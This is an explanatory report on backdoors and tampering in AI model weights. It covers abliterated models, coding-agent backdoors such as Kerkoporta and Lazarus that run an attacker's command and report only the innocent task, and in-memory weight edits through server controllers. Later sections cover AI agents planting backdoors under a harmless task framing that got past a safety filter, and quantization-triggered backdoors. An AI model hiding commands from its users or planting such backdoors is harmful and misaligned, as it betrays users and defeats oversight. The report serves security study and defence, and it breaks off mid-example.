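Many people download altered models from strangers, which PoisonGPT had left in some doubt, and they often do so because of the alteration. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can change the weights can largely remove that training, as the PrisonBreak attack did with three bit flips. The filters a company places around its own chatbot don't protect a downloaded model, because they aren't part of the weights. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label for models that no longer refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because each of these models was altered on purpose, a user who compares one with its original will always find changes, and can't easily tell whether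 any of them is a backdoor.

Better performance is another reason to choose an altered copy, and it attracts users who are more cautious. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-weight models for coding agents, and some of the altered models scored higher on standard tests than the originals. A developer who compared one of these models with its original would have had a good reason to install the backdoored version.

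A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The model outputs a request for an action in a fixed format, and the harness carries it out, often with all of the user's permissions. Like a poisoned chatbot, a poisoned agent can mislead the user, but it can also delete the user's files. Several agents now use similar formats, so a malicious request that works in one can work in another.

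The team, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, tested two models, three harnesses and three kinds of harm: leaking data, tampering with the system and making it unusable. The trigger was in something the agent read while working, such as the contents of a file. In their example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished notes in the code, and one of the search results contains the trigger. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search, then tells the user only about the search.

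The highest attack success rate was 96.2%. Syros and colleagues could make the backdoor work across different harnesses or tie it to one, which would let an attacker target the users of a particular product. This took more work than Paxton-Fear's demonstration. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the team had to train them further, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place.

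Once the attacker publishes the model, they can't choose who installs it or which harness that person uses, and they still have to get the trigger into something the agent will read. In the team's examples, the model's written reasoning also refers to the trigger before the model acts, so an operator who monitors that reasoning might catch the attack even when the final reply looks innocent.

Microsoft considered the risk serious enough to warn its customers. In November 2026 its security researchers, including three who worked on *Kerkoporta*, published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned training data and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

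## Weights changed inside a running chatbot server

Downloading a model from its real publisher and checking the file's signature protects against a fake like PoisonGPT, but an attacker can still change the weights after a server has loaded them. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated this in October 2026 on an NVIDIA computing platform. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. The attack came through hardware that runs independently of the server's operating system, where ordinary security software couldn't observe it.

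### The two altered answers

In one example, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, calls the increase significant and reports that the researchers changed the weights remotely. In another example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home rather than seek medical care immediately. According to SunMedia's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (2026), such an attack can take less than a minute, and users notice nothing.

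The minute probably covers only the change itself. An attacker must first work out which weights to alter and by how much, which took up to three days for the OneFlip backdoor. Someone with a copy of the model can do that work in advance on their own computer.

The bad medical advice would be easier to catch than the forecast. Chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, so a doctor or a tester using standard medical questions would recognise the answer as dangerous, though the patient might not. A forecast about Taiwan has no agreed right answer. If a model would normally output a probability of 10% and an altered copy outputs 25%, an analyst who sees only the second figure has no reason to suspect tampering.

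Officials already rely on AI for this kind of work. Kalaycı mentions a faulty AI-assisted US intelligence report from spring 2026 that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear components. Kalaycı does not suggest that anyone had tampered with the AI, but a deliberate error could have done the same harm.

Two altered answers prove that an attacker can steer a running model, but they are weak evidence that the attacker can do so without affecting other answers. A change that shifts one answer can make others worse, as it did in the TFL attack. An operator who regularly asked a loaded model many unrelated questions might notice similar damage after an attack like Eclypsium's.

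### Two ways into the server's memory

An AI server contains several small computers besides its main processors and graphics cards. Eclypsium assumed that the attacker already had access to one of two kinds.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) sits on the server's main circuit board and lets administrators manage the machine remotely. They can use it to restart the server or install a new operating system, even when the main processors are off. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It handles network and storage traffic, which frees the main processors for other work.

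DPUs can read and write a server's memory directly, which speeds up transfers because the main processors don't have to copy the data. Kalaycı explains that an attacker with access to the DPU can read and change the code and data in that memory. The attacker can therefore overwrite some of the weights after the server has checked and loaded the model, and the server goes on answering questions with the new values.

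The attack also requires certain protections to be off. The usual one against this kind of access is the IOMMU, which was also the barrier between a hijacked graphics card and the rest of the computer in the Rowhammer attacks.

An attacker who writes to memory through a device has far more control than one who uses Rowhammer. They can set a weight to any value and don't need to find a weak memory cell. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch the change, because the hardware treats it as a normal write and calculates matching check bits.

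Administrators would see very little sign of the change. Server security software mostly monitors events such as a new program starting, a file changing or a user logging in, and a direct write to memory causes none of these. The usual performance charts would also look normal.

### A verified file and altered weights

Model signing, which NVIDIA uses for models that its customers download, protects the model file. But the server calculates its answers from the copy of the weights in memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out that these calculations need direct access to the weight values. Once loaded, the file has no further effect on the answers unless the server reloads it.

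The two-class network from the start of the report can illustrate the problem. With inputs of 1 and 2, class A beats class B by 1.0 to 0.8. Suppose an attacker raises B's second weight from 0.3 to 0.45, but only in memory:

| Event | Weight in the file | Weight in memory | File passes its check | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server loads the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | A |
| Attacker changes the memory | 0.3 | 0.45 | Yes | B |
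| Server reloads the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | A |

An administrator could check the file every hour and never find anything wrong. If a customer complained about a strange answer, the administrator might restart the server, get the right answer to the same question and conclude that the customer was mistaken.

Eclypsium's full report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, calls this difference between the trusted file and the running model an "integrity gap". International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) quotes a passage that extends the problem to other things a server keeps in memory, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the adapter (a small set of extra weights that some operators add to specialise a model). An attacker can change either one without touching the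 model's main weights.

Hardware attestation, which lets an outsider verify that a machine is running approved software, can also miss weights changed after startup. Intel notes that it mainly covers measurements taken when the machine or program starts, and NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at startup.

Reloading the file restores the original weights, but the attacker may still have access to the server. BMCs and DPUs run on firmware, which is software stored in the device itself, so reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disk doesn't change it. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes flaws that would let a remote attacker plant a lasting backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX AI servers. The attacker could then control all the software on the server and change the weights again after every restart.

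Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) argues that a compromise at this level makes higher-level security controls completely ineffective. That is true of a program that checks the weights from inside the compromised server, since the attacker could alter the program too, but it is too strong as a general rule. An operator could still compare the server's answers with those from a clean copy of the model on a second server, because an attacker on the first server can't change the answers from the second.

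### NVIDIA's reply

An NVIDIA spokesperson said that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protection effectively blocks this route. Eclypsium answers that security controls work only as well as their owners configure and use them. The two positions are compatible because the demonstration assumed that the protections were off, but the companies differ in how much they expect of server operators.

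Experience with graphics cards gives some support to Eclypsium. A6000 owners commonly leave error correction off, and NVIDIA still has to remind owners to check the IOMMU. Large cloud companies probably protect their servers better, because they have more expertise than a university laboratory and more to lose. However, there seems to be no public count of AI servers running without these protections.

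NVIDIA also offers a stronger defence, confidential computing, which is meant to protect a model even from the machine's administrators. In the version NVIDIA describes for cloud servers, the model arrives encrypted and signed and goes straight into encrypted memory. The system releases the key only after the hardware passes attestation. The hardware also keeps other devices out of the protected memory, so confidential computing should stop an attacker who controls only a DPU or a BMC. It would not stop someone who had found a flaw in the protection, or a malicious program running inside the protected area with the model.

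An attack through a DPU is awkward for NVIDIA, which markets its BlueField DPUs as protection for AI data centres. A DPU suits this job because it runs separately from the server's operating system and can keep monitoring the server after an intruder has taken over that system. The same separation helps an intruder who takes over the DPU. Companies that use DPUs for security therefore have to protect the DPUs' firmware at least as carefully as the servers.

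### Commercial interests and outside review

Eclypsium benefits if companies worry about firmware, because it sells a platform that checks graphics cards, servers and management controllers in AI data centres. It argues that operators trust this hardware blindly. It also has a business connection with NVIDIA, whose start-up programme it joined in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025).

NVIDIA's involvement makes the demonstration somewhat more believable, since the company had little reason to help exaggerate a weakness in its own platform. But it did have a reason to draw attention to the protections it sells. Around the same time, it announced a new security platform that it said would guard against hardware attacks and monitor AI agents more closely.

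CNN, which first reported the findings, asked two hardware security experts with no part in the work to review them (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). They considered the findings credible and worth taking seriously. Their review is good evidence that the method is technically sound, though weaker evidence than a second team repeating the attack would be. It does not show how often an attacker would find a server in the necessary state. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

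### How hard the access is to get

Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are supposed to be on a separate network that only administrators can reach, but many are not. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security company runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from manufacturers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Its scans also found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. These findings make the access that the attack assumes seem more plausible, but they don't show how many chatbots an attacker could reach this way, because they cover servers of every kind and an exposed controller isn't necessarily vulnerable.

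*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An intruder there can change the weights with ordinary software. Even Eclypsium doesn't consider firmware the easiest way to reach the weights.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated such an attack in their laboratory at Stealthium, a company that sells monitoring for graphics cards. They used a malicious module written in Python, the language most AI software uses, to make a ROME edit to a model's weights in graphics memory. Security tools that monitor only the main processor miss the edit because it happens on the graphics card. An attacker could hide such a module in a software package that the operator installs, and would then not need a BMC or DPU.

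Firmware is harder to break into than this, but it hides attackers better and lets them survive a reinstallation. Those advantages matter most to a patient attacker with a particular victim in mind. Eclypsium suggests that states such as China, Russia or the United States could use these methods against chosen users. A server reserved for one government department would be a better target for this than a public chatbot. A public chatbot may spread its users over thousands of servers, so tampering with one would affect only a small and changing share of the answers.

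### What else the attacker could do

Besides changing the weights, someone who can read and write all of a server's memory could copy users' conversations, steal passwords and encryption keys, or shut the service down. If the model is secret, they could also try to copy its weights, which may be worth more to them than making the chatbot give false answers.

Even an attacker who wants false answers has easier methods that require no knowledge of how the model's weights work. They could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat an invasion of Taiwan as likely, or replace the text of an answer just before it leaves the server.

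Changing the weights has some advantages for an attacker over these methods. An altered system prompt is readable text that an administrator may notice, and a user can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal it. The model might also fail to follow an instruction that conflicts with its safety training, such as one to keep patients with chest pain away from hospital. To replace finished answers, an attacker has to decide which ones to change and write something that fits each conversation. An altered model does this automatically, and if someone finds a bad answer, it looks like one of the mistakes chatbots often make.

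An attacker has the most reason to change the weights when the model writes software. In a report that Geller quotes, Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could make a model more likely to weaken certificate validation, the check that a program is talking to the genuine website. The model might also suggest an unsafe dependency (outside code that a program relies on). A developer who accepts the suggestion carries the flaw into their own product, where it remains even after the chatbot's operator restarts the server and replaces the compromised hardware.

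## Seven rewritten neurons that make an AI agent run an attacker's command

A coding agent runs commands itself, often before anyone has read them, whereas a chatbot's insecure code does no harm until a developer accepts it. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Microsoft's AI Red Team gave a coding agent a hidden command by rewriting seven neurons in its language model. They call the method Lazarus. The altered model works normally until a trigger phrase appears somewhere in what it reads. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) calls a model altered in this way a "sleeper agent".

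The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration with ten edited neurons. One of the researchers asked an agent to repair a web server. The agent ran on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, and behaved normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model output a command to download a script from the internet and run it. The script ran with full administrator rights, though only inside a test container, and printed a banner with the demonstration's name.

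### Neurons the model can do without

Bit-flip attackers look for the few weights that a model can't work without. Lazarus instead starts with dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The definition depends on this effect rather than on the size of a neuron's output, because a neuron with a small output can still matter to the answers.

Zeng and colleagues measured this effect by forcing groups of neurons in the last feed-forward block to zero and comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, this block has more than 12,000 neurons. Forcing 128 well-chosen ones to zero shifted at most about 2% of the probability between tokens, on average. The same was true of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. An attacker who needs seven neurons therefore has many candidates, and overwriting them degrades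 the model very little.

### When a neuron fires and what it adds

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function similar to the ReLU, which leaves a large positive sum almost unchanged and turns a strongly negative one into nearly zero. Neurons in most current language models also have a second set of input weights, which produces another weighted sum that multiplies the result, but the example below leaves out this second set.

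The neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the model's calculation when it fires. After the last feed-forward block, the model does little more than score the possible next tokens, so suitable output weights in that block can raise one token's score far above the rest.

Suppose a model's normal calculation gives "Done" a score of 6 and "print" a score of 1 for the next word. A rewritten neuron adds four times its output to the score of "print". In an ordinary session, the neuron's sum is −8, which the activation function turns into about −0.003, so "print" stays at about 1 and the model writes "Done". When the trigger is present, the sum is 3, which the function turns into about 2.9. This raises the score of "print" to about 12.4, so the model writes "print".

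One such neuron forces one token, so a command needs about as many neurons as it has tokens. The neurons have to fire in the right order, and the way language models write makes this possible. A model produces one token at a time and takes everything written so far into account when it chooses the next. Each neuron can therefore respond to the trigger combined with the part of the command that the model has already written. Two neurons could force the harmless command "print hello" like this:

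| What the model has in front of it | First neuron | Second neuron | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Near zero | Near zero | The model's own choice |
| Text with the trigger | Fires | Near zero | "print" |
| The same text, then "print" | Near zero | Fires | "hello" |
| The same text, then "print hello" | Near zero | Near zero | The model's own choice |

The method works only if text with the trigger produces a recognisably different pattern of numbers inside the model from text without it. Zeng and colleagues proved that one neuron per token is enough if the two patterns are cleanly separable and a few technical conditions hold. They checked how separable the patterns are in real models by training a simple classifier on the numbers that enter the last feed-forward block. The classifier was accurate after a few examples for triggers that appeared while the agent was working,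 but needed more for triggers in the user's request.

The classifier also did better than chance on text that stopped just before the trigger, so some of the signal evidently comes from the kind of task the agent is doing. This suggests that a rewritten neuron may respond partly to the context as well as to the trigger.

### A few tokens are enough

Seven tokens leave little room for an attack, but a command to download and run a script is only a handful of tokens long. The script is stored outside the model, so it can be any length, and the attacker can change it long after publishing the model.

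The agent's permissions determine what the script can do. A terminal lets the agent run the command, and a network connection lets it fetch the script and send data back. If the agent also has the user's credentials, such as passwords and access keys for cloud accounts, the script can steal them. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, provide all of this by default, and Zeng and colleagues compare the result to giving the attacker a remote login as the user. In a chatbot with no tools, the same edit would produce only an odd line of text.

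The trigger can be an ordinary string in the user's request, a file or a program's output. An attacker could choose the name of one company's code repository, so the backdoor stays inactive for everyone else, or the name of a server the agent sees only once it has reached an important system. This makes Lazarus harder to filter than prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A filter can look for suspicious instructions, but a repository name or an error message contains none.

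### How often it worked

For the main tests, the team used a short command that prints a harmless marker. They checked whether the altered model's predicted tokens on recorded agent sessions contained the complete command. The table covers triggers that appeared while the agent was working, which were strings found in about half of all agent sessions, such as "yml" for Nemotron and "django" for Qwen. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical.

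| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions | Attack success rate (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0.0024 |

In more than 2,000 recorded sessions per model without the trigger, none of the four versions produced the command. After 23 examples, Nemotron reproduced the command almost every time the trigger appeared, and more examples mainly brought its ordinary predictions closer to the original model's. Qwen needed far more examples to produce the command reliably, but its ordinary predictions hardly changed with few or many examples.

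The figure of 23 examples slightly understates the data and tuning the attack used. The team used those sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without, to set the weights of neurons it had already chosen using a larger collection of sessions. It also tried 18 combinations of settings and picked one using a separate set of examples. An attacker with only 23 sessions might do worse.

Recorded sessions are also easier to control than live ones, so the team let the altered Nemotron generate its own text for up to two turns. It produced the command in about 99% of sessions with the trigger. In one of the two setups, it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger (about three of 2,169). The trigger in that setup was "yml", a common file ending in software projects, so it may have appeared after the recorded part of the session ended. If it never appeared, one unexplained command in every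 700 sessions would probably expose the tampering in a widely used model before long.

The third model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. On the sessions that the team used to choose its settings, the altered Gemma produced the command 98.7% of the time when the trigger was in the user's request and every time when it appeared later. These rates probably overstate how well the edit works, because Qwen reached 98% on the equivalent sessions but only 83.7% in the final test, which included an agent program not used to fit the edit. The Hacker News reports rates from 51% to 99.5% across Qwen and Gemma, depending on the setup. Zeng and colleagues think both models may need more training data to respond reliably in longer sessions when the trigger appears during the work.

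### The effect on ordinary work

The team ran the original Qwen and two altered versions on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. None of the questions contained the trigger. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
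| Original | 61.67 | 65.83 | 46.59 |
| Altered, trigger in the user's request | 57.50 | 65.42 | 42.05 |
| Altered, trigger during the work | 60.42 | 65.83 | 42.05 |

On Terminal-Bench, the original model completed 41 of 88 tasks and the two altered versions completed 37 each. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference could be chance, but the edits may have done slight harm because both altered versions scored lower by the same amount. A company that downloaded only an altered version would have no reason to find a score of 37 suspicious.

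### Earlier backdoors edited by hand

Researchers edited backdoors directly into image classifiers years before anyone did it to an agent. In 2018, Yingqi Liu and colleagues computed a trigger that strongly activated certain neurons, then retrained part of the network to respond to it. In 2020, Dumford and Scheirer changed selected weights of an image network without retraining it. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors in several kinds of network without poisoned data or further training. An attacker needs only one wrong answer from an image classifier, so a hand-edited backdoor has to raise just one score. OneFlip later did this by flipping a single bit, using a feature that is almost inactive in ordinary pictures.

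In *Fine-Pruning*, another 2018 paper, Kang Liu and colleagues defended against backdoors by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean data, where a backdoor might be hidden, and then training the network a little more. This might also remove a Lazarus edit, but Zeng and colleagues point out that a particular pruning rule may miss a neuron even if its impact is low.

Language models made the problem harder because a useful backdoor has to produce a whole sequence of tokens. In 2024, *BadEdit* adapted ROME-style fact editing so that a trigger led to a chosen output. Such edits spread the change over many weights and, according to Zeng and colleagues, lose exact control as the output gets longer. A changed word may matter little in a false statement, but one wrong character can make a command useless. In 2025, *BadMoE* hid backdoors in the rarely used experts of mixture-of-experts models.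 Lazarus keeps exact control by giving each token its own neuron, and it works in models without separate experts.

*Kerkoporta*, which shares two researchers with Lazarus, needed further training to plant its backdoors in coding agents and more training to repair the damage. Lazarus changes only the chosen neurons, and its team could calculate working changes directly, without training. These changes often shifted the model's ordinary predictions considerably, so the team refined them with a few hundred training steps on the same neurons.

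### An AI agent found the idea

In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea of Lazarus, which is to rewrite individual dormant neurons so that they fire one after another. It also built an early version. Zeng and colleagues write that Claude made the discovery autonomously, but they also call this a "targeted use" of the agent, so people presumably directed it towards the problem. The researchers shared the finding with security teams inside and outside Microsoft, then spent months working out the theory, testing other models and developing defences before they published in November.

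By then, other researchers were having AI do the entire job. Earlier that month, Takehi and colleagues had described "weight-space programming", in which a language model reads another network's weights and edits them to meet a goal stated in plain language. They used GPT-6 Astra to make a small Qwen model better at mathematics. Other groups soon tried the same approach with malicious goals.

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, plant backdoors for less than $30 each. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access, where each could examine a target model, edit its weights and try out the result on a small set of images. A separate program tested each attempt on hidden images and returned only the overall scores. The rules prohibited training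 and automated search, and they limited how often the agent could run the target model.

Three of the targets were content moderators, which decide whether an image breaks a website's rules. The agents had to make them approve any image that carried a faint pattern. The pattern could change each pixel by at most four brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice. The backdoors worked on 93% to 100% of images, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points. Each successful run took 1 to 2.5 hours.

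The other two targets read text in pictures, and Opus 5.5 had to make them answer "1337" whatever the document said. PaliGemma-3B did so on every image with the pattern. Qwen2-VL-2B did so on 96% of scanned documents but only 78% of till receipts, because the pattern often failed on tall, narrow images. It worked on every receipt whose height was less than 1.5 times its width, but on only 55% of those whose height was two to three times their width. When it failed, the model still gave a garbled version of "1337" instead of the right answer.

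Anthropic's safety filter stopped one run, in which Mythos 5.2 was working on LlavaGuard, the smallest moderator, after half an hour and about $8 of computing. Every other run finished. The instructions presented the job as a harmless editing task, so these results are weak evidence of how the filter would treat an open request for a backdoor.

For the two moderators that write out their verdicts, the agents used a small group of neurons, each responsible for one token of the answer, much as Lazarus does. They also tended to pick neurons nearly inactive on ordinary images. The agents probably didn't copy the idea from Microsoft's paper, since they had no internet access and Anthropic had released both models before Microsoft published it. Capable models seem to arrive at this design fairly easily.

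They didn't always use the same approach. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model that outputs only a probability, Opus 5.5 changed the final layer to favour the answer "safe". Mythos 5.2 changed the part that processes images so that it represented any picture with the pattern as a blank grey square, which the unaltered rest of the model correctly classified as safe.

Dabholkar and colleagues found that quantising the altered models to 8 or 4 bits damaged many of the backdoors. The ShieldGemma model that Opus had edited kept its backdoor at both precisions, and PaliGemma kept its backdoor at 4 bits. In most other cases, the backdoor stopped working and the model lost much of its normal function, although the unaltered originals still worked after the same conversion. A user who quantised one of these models would probably conclude that it was faulty and delete it.

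### Which models can plant a backdoor

Wang and colleagues, whose experiment with GPT-6 Astra and a news classifier was described earlier, gave the same task to four other general-purpose language models. They also added two simpler targets, a small network that recognises handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs. The rules were stricter than in *TrojanMaxxing* because the editing model was given only the weights and a description of the backdoor, with no examples from the task, and could not run the target to test its edits. The table gives the attack success rate and, where it varied, the accuracy on ordinary inputs after editing, both as percentages.

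| Editing model | Digits: success | Photographs: success | Photographs: accuracy | News: success | News: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 90.53 | 100 | 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 83.54 | 0.88 | 94.45 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 100 | 85.83 | 0.94 | 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 69.47 | 3.45 | 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 0.99 | 94.75 |

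All five editors planted a working backdoor in the digit network without reducing its accuracy of 94.99%, and Astra needed to change only six weights. Four editors succeeded with the photograph classifier, but three of them lowered its accuracy, originally 91.96%, by 6 to 22 percentage points, which an operator would probably notice. Only Astra succeeded with the news classifier, which had an accuracy of 94.79% before the edits and was the only target that was itself a language model.

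Larger edits did not work better. Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights in the news classifier without planting the backdoor, while Astra planted it by changing 119,300. Smaller edits weren't necessarily less damaging either. Of the four that succeeded on photographs, DeepSeek changed the fewest weights and did the most damage.

The table shows only one edited model for each combination, so we can't tell from it how often an editor would succeed over repeated attempts. The ban on running the target also makes the task harder than it would be for a real attacker. In *TrojanMaxxing*, the agents ran each target more than 2,000 times and used most of those runs to correct side effects. Some of the editors that failed here might have succeeded if they had been allowed to do the same.

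### What an attacker still has to do

All of these attacks require write access to the weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems among the possible ways to get it, so models that a company builds for itself are also exposed.

The attacker must also know something about the victim's harness, because command formats differ between harnesses. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover many formats with a single edit to Qwen3.6-27B, this time using a command that deletes a decoy folder. They fitted the edit on 15 formats and tested it with three harnesses. The edited model produced the exact command in 75% of triggered sessions with one harness whose format was among the 15, and in 26% with another. With the third harness, whose format was not among them, the rate was 40%.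 An attacker who publishes a model publicly can therefore expect many failures, while an insider who knows which harness a company uses can fit the edit to that harness.

These rates measure only how often the model writes the command. The team did not measure how often the complete attack succeeds against a protected computer, where the download might fail or security software might stop the script.

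Microsoft told reporters that it had not seen attackers use the technique. This is mildly reassuring at best, because an investigator who found a malicious command in an agent's log would probably suspect prompt injection first and might never examine the weights. Examining them would be worthwhile, since the team's detector caught most of the edits the team had made.

The command is easier to spot than a false fact or a subtle flaw in generated code. It appears in plain text in the agent's output, and a person approving each command could refuse it. Many people use agents to avoid approving every step, so Microsoft also recommends running generated code in a sandbox with restricted internet access. In such a sandbox, the altered model would still write the command, but the download would fail.

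## Weights that misbehave only after conversion or on certain hardware

Quantising a model destroyed many of the backdoors that Anthropic's models had planted, but an attacker can also build a model that starts to misbehave when somebody quantises it. The published checkpoint passes its tests, and users activate the hidden behaviour when they convert it to a smaller format. Other checkpoints behave differently on two machines that load the same file. The attacker does not have to change the weights after publishing them in either case, so checking that a download matches the original does not detect the attack.

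### Different weights that round to the same number

When quantisation rounds weights to a grid with steps of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. An attacker can therefore move a weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without changing the quantised model.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) attacked language models by exploiting the fact that different weights can round to the same value, as others had already done with small image classifiers. They first trained a model to misbehave. Then they calculated the range within which each weight could change and still round to the same quantized value. Finally, they trained the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The resulting model behaved well at full precision, but quantizing it still produced the harmful version.

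Suppose a tiny model chooses between a secure and an insecure line of code. Each option has two weights, and both inputs are 1, so an option's score is the sum of its weights.

| Version | Weights for "secure" | Weights for "insecure" | Scores at full precision | Scores after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to misbehave | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.31 and 0.41 | 0.60 and 0.72 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Trained to behave again | 0.34 and 0.34 | 0.26 and 0.36 | 0.68 and 0.62 | 0.6 and 0.7 |

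The second version produces the secure line until somebody rounds its weights. In real formats, the largest weight in a group sets the spacing of that group's grid, so the team did not change those weights. Models with more large weights have wider spacing, which lets the attacker change the other weights more without changing their rounded values.

In the main experiment, the team measured how often an automatic checker found no security flaws in a model's code. The original StarCoder-3b, a small coding model, wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. The altered version reached 82.6% at full precision, which would have made it look like the better choice, but only 2.8% after conversion to 8 bits. The tampering also worked in two 4-bit formats, because the team had kept each weight within the ranges for all three formats.

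### The formats people download

The 2024 attack worked on simple formats that users can produce in moments. Many people instead download models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Its popular "k-quant" types adjust the grid to fit each group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore shift the grid for its neighbours, so an attacker cannot calculate exact ranges.

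In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that approximate ranges were enough. They mostly let a weight move only towards the value it would round to. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B before and after conversion. In the last two columns, the attacker wanted the model to refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses, or to mention McDonald's in its answers.

| Bits in the target format | Secure code | Harmless requests refused | Answers naming McDonald's |
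|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 → 19.9 | 1.5 → 29.3 | 0.7 → 48.5 |
| 3 | 100.0 → 13.5 | 1.7 → 25.3 | 0.6 → 78.1 |
| 4 | 99.9 → 20.0 | 1.4 → 24.2 | 0.6 → 86.9 |
| 5 | 99.7 → 17.9 | 1.5 → 21.7 | 0.7 → 84.6 |
| 6 | 100.0 → 19.0 | 1.6 → 25.9 | 0.7 → 80.5 |

The unaltered model wrote secure code 71.5% of the time. The attack worked about as well at 6 bits as at 4, even though the finer grid at 6 bits leaves little room to hide changes. A single altered model could also target nine GGUF types at once, but the results were less consistent, with between 11% and 44% of its code secure after conversion. In a separate test, a chat model complied with 8% of harmful requests before conversion to 4 bits and 94% after.

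The team had less success with two other popular methods, GPTQ and HQQ. The insecure-code attack still worked on both, but the altered models named McDonald's in barely 1% of answers. *Widening the Gap*, presented in 2026, overcame much of this limitation with an attack that works on GPTQ, AWQ and a more advanced family of GGUF types. It plants a few very large weights, which cause smaller weights in the same group to round to zero. If the largest weight in a group is 1 and the grid has seven steps on each side of zero, a weight of 0.3 rounds to about 0.29. If the attacker adds a weight of 10 to the group, each step grows to about 1.4 and the 0.3 rounds to zero. The attacker can therefore predict which weights the conversion will erase.

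Conversion can also activate a backdoor in an agent, even without producing a new file. In *AGENTQ* (2026), two servers loaded the same checkpoint, one at 16 bits and one at 4. When a tool's output contained the trigger, a Qwen model with nine billion weights carried out the attack in all 30 trials at 4 bits and in none at 16. Forcing the agent's requests into an approved format stopped it from choosing the attacker's tool, but not from passing harmful values to a permitted tool.

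The problem can arise even when the base model is trustworthy. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that needs only a malicious adapter on top of an unaltered model. The attacker can also be the person who converts the model. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), the attacker plants the backdoor by manipulating the rounding. This matters for GGUF because volunteers often convert other people's models and upload the results.

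One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding, which pushes many of them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. In the 2024 experiments, the right amount raised the share of secure code written by an 8-bit Phi-2, another small model, from 18.5% to 97.5%. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, while ten times as much ruined the model's ability to write working programs. The right amount varies between models, so a user would have to find it by testing.

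### Sums that depend on the order

Hardware can produce a similar effect because computers round the result of each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to the first has no effect. The same three numbers can therefore give two different totals:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

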